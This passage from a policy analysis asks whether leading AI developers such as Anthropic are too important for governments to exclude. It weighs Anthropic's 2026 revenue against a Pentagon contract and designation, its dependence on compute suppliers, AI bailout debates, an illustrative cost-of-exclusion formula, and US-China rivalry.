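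In February 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. The $200 million ceiling on its two-year Pentagon agreement was about 1.4 percent of that, or 0.7 percent if spread over both years, so the government could not do Anthropic much harm just by cancelling the contract.

The company then grew very fast. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $47 billion by about the end of May. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, the entire Pentagon agreement was worth little more than a day's revenue.

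Any harm from the designation has to be measured against what Anthropic would have earned without it. Suppose the designation cost the company $3 billion a year in lost sales. Without that loss, its annualised revenue would have reached $50 billion instead of $47 billion, and its growth since February would have been 257 percent instead of 236 percent. The loss could not be detected from the actual figures alone, because they would still show revenue more than tripling.

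Anthropic also lacked the computing power to meet demand easily. When a company has customers waiting, losing one sale may free capacity for another, so the loss shows up in revenue only when capacity catches up with demand. The publicity that put Claude at the top of the app charts may have hidden other losses. Judge Lin also suspended the broadest measures after four weeks, so the revenue figures mostly reflect a much milder exclusion than the one Hegseth announced.

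Anthropic's own statements, however, suggest that the government's actions could seriously hurt its business, though these statements are not neutral. It told the court that it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*, but it needed to show serious harm to get an injunction. Its draft prospectus said that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the government's actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies put almost anything that might go wrong into a prospectus, partly so that investors can't sue them later, and Anthropic's included human extinction, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

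Anthropic's sales grew more slowly in the third quarter, by about 45 percent. Thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competition from OpenAI and to several Claude models that customers disliked. If that is right, being slightly behind OpenAI for a few months affected Anthropic's sales more visibly than the Pentagon's actions did.

### What the developers themselves need

The argument that AI developers are too important to exclude is based only on what governments need from them. A major power has its own territory and army, and usually a large economy that can make most of what it needs, whereas a leading AI developer buys nearly everything it needs from a few other companies.

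Anthropic's chips come largely from one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists the dangers Anthropic sees in this, including conflict with China, trade restrictions and natural disasters. Losing access to TSMC badly hurt Huawei, even though Huawei had other business to fall back on.

Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing power. Several of these companies also sell competing models, so they might favour their own products in pricing or in access to chips. Anthropic has agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years. It has also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion into 2029 to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, which makes one of the models that replaced Claude at the Pentagon. Once all the capacity is available, the SpaceXAI payments will be about $37 billion a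 year, more than half of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Most of these payments are fixed, but Anthropic's income depends on how much customers use its models. An exclusion that took away a fifth of its customers would leave most of its computing bills unchanged. Thezvi puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Those commitments are possible only because investors have been willing to supply money. Thezvi calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it could survive a bad year or two. But $131 billion is only about a sixth of what it has promised to spend. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, gives its founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. That makes a hostile takeover very difficult, but investors can still refuse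 to buy more shares.

AI developers depend most on their home government. Four days after the order against Fable 5, Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that the difficulty for investors was that the government could shut the company down. An American developer cannot easily escape by moving abroad, because US export controls can cover its models and the chips that run them. The US government can also order a developer to keep working, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act.

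These dependencies do give the suppliers a reason to defend the developer. If a government destroyed Anthropic, Amazon and SpaceXAI would lose a customer that had promised each of them over $100 billion. They could rent the chips to somebody else, but perhaps at a lower price, and not if the other developers were failing too.

### Too big to fail

A company is "too big to fail" if its collapse would harm so many others that the government would have to rescue it. The phrase comes from banking, and people began applying it seriously to AI in November 2025. That month, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the company hoped banks, investors and perhaps the government would help finance its data centres, and she mentioned a federal "backstop". Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that she had chosen the wrong word.

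David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, replied that there would be no federal bailout. The United States had at least five major developers, he said, and if one failed, others would take its place. Altman agreed that taxpayers should not rescue companies from their own bad decisions, and said his own company should be allowed to fail. (OpenAI had asked the White House only the previous month to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, so it was not against public help as such.)

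Sacks's answer works if one company fails, but not if several fail together. Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem* cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies and their suppliers financed one another. The deals involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, and depended on $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If one company in such a chain stopped paying, its suppliers would be in trouble and might be unable to support their other customers.

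Politicians have promised not to bail out AI companies. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Schiff (2026) put AI at 3.6 percent of the American economy, with nearly $1 trillion of investment this year, and wrote that taxpayers would not cover the losses. House progressives had already drafted a resolution against bailouts in October (Common Dreams, *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*). Horowitz, a conservative, also opposes a bailout. But such promises are easy to make before a crisis. Schiff recalls that both parties reluctantly approved the bank rescue in 2008, when the alternative looked worse.

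A government can also rescue a company in less obvious ways than paying it. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer borrow the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. Their examples include a bill that would make data centres easier to build, and a White House request in November that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. The distinction is useful, but they apply it so broadly that almost any policy an industry likes would count as a covert bailout, even if no company needed saving.

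A company can be too big to fail without being too important to exclude. A rescue protects a company's lenders and the people who rely on its services, but it doesn't protect its managers or oblige the government to buy its products. When the US government saved the insurer AIG in 2008, it took a stake of nearly 80 percent and replaced the chief executive. A government could keep an AI developer's data centres running after a bankruptcy and still bar its models from military systems.

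Government ownership might offer more protection, since a government would lose money by excluding a company it partly owns. The Trump administration has acquired stakes in 41 businesses, according to a Cato Institute count (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). In July 2026 Altman reportedly discussed offering the government 5 percent of OpenAI (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*). Trump told Time magazine that he might take stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

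But ownership also gives a government more control. Trump called for the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel to resign. Days later, he announced a government stake of about a tenth of the company, and the chief executive kept his job.

### Three imagined exclusions

The Pentagon could replace Claude partly because comparable models existed. Other situations would be harder, and a simple formula helps to compare them. Suppose a government gets value V from AI models each year. Removing a developer costs S once, for new software, security approvals and retraining. The replacement loses a fraction g of the yearly value, and this lasts T years. Then:

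Cost of exclusion = S + V × g × T

Let V be $10 billion and S be $500 million. These figures, and the values of g and T below, are illustrative.

If the excluded developer is one of several equals and its replacement is just as good, g is zero and the cost is $500 million. The remaining developers have little reason to object, since they gain the business, and the government can expect them to accept its terms after seeing what happened to the one that refused. This is close to Anthropic's position in 2026. But each exclusion makes the next one more expensive, because the government has fewer suppliers left and they can ask for more. A government that had excluded three of its four suppliers would depend on a single one, as the Pentagon did in 2025.

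If a single developer is ahead, and the next-best model is 30 percent less useful and takes a year to catch up, the cost rises sevenfold to $3.5 billion. The leading model might be worth far more than that if it could find weaknesses in any country's software before its rivals could. Anthropic had something like this on a small scale with Mythos.

A long lead protects a developer better abroad than at home. The developer's home government would be unlikely to exclude it but would still intervene. It could force the company to supply the model, buy a controlling stake or restrict who else may use the model, and a bigger lead would give it stronger reasons to do so. A foreign government can't compel an American company to do anything outside that government's territory, so it would have to accept the developer's terms or do without the model.

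If the government excluded all the leading developers at once, it would have to use older models or ones with published weights. If these were 20 percent less useful and the exclusion lasted three years, it would cost the government $6.5 billion. That figure covers only the government's own use. Banning the developers from the whole economy would also harm their customers, lenders and the owners of their data centres. The developers would oppose such a ban together, and no rival would gain from it.

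A small country without an AI industry could exclude a leading AI developer with only modest harm to other countries, much as Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks. The US government has the most power to exclude these developers, because most of them are American, but it would also lose the most. Exclusion would be most likely after a disaster that, like the COVID-19 pandemic, made continuing look more dangerous than stopping.

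### Whether rivalry with China protects the industry

American officials often say that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. That goal is a reason not to weaken any leading American developer. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic, Jack Shanahan, a former head of the department's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that "Xi Jinping is thrilled" and that the government could not claim to want to dominate AI while attacking one of the country's most important AI companies.

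The Pentagon went ahead anyway. From its point of view this was consistent, because the United States could lose one military supplier of AI models and still have OpenAI, Google and xAI. Competition with China is a reason to have strong developers, but it doesn't require any particular one. Sacks's remark that others would take a failed company's place applies here too.

The government treated Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train leading models, very differently. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after he had lost the job over alleged misconduct. Mint reports that Trump had pressed for his return and called it vital to keeping the lead over China. Horowitz, citing the Washington Post, adds that Pentagon officials had discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure the board. Nvidia is harder to replace than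 Anthropic, which may explain the difference. But Huang was also a close ally of Trump, who had called Anthropic's leaders radical leftists, so it is hard to say how much Nvidia's importance protected him.

The rivalry better protects the American industry as a whole. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, an American ban on all leading models would let them take the lead within a year, unless China stopped too. An agreement binding both countries would remove most of this objection. Without one, a president considering such a ban would have to explain why he was giving up the lead. According to Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, Trump has said he will not even allow "robust regulation".

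Horowitz argues that national security should not become "a blank check" for companies that borrowed too much. He is objecting to rescues, but the same objection applies to shielding developers from exclusion. Nearly every large developer, including one that has broken the law, can claim to be helping the country beat China, so a government that always accepted this claim could never punish any of them.

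Governments outside the contest between the United States and China have less reason to accept this argument. The Australian government need not worry that banning an American chatbot from its offices would let China overtake it. Washington can also restrict its own companies for national security reasons, as it did with Fable 5.
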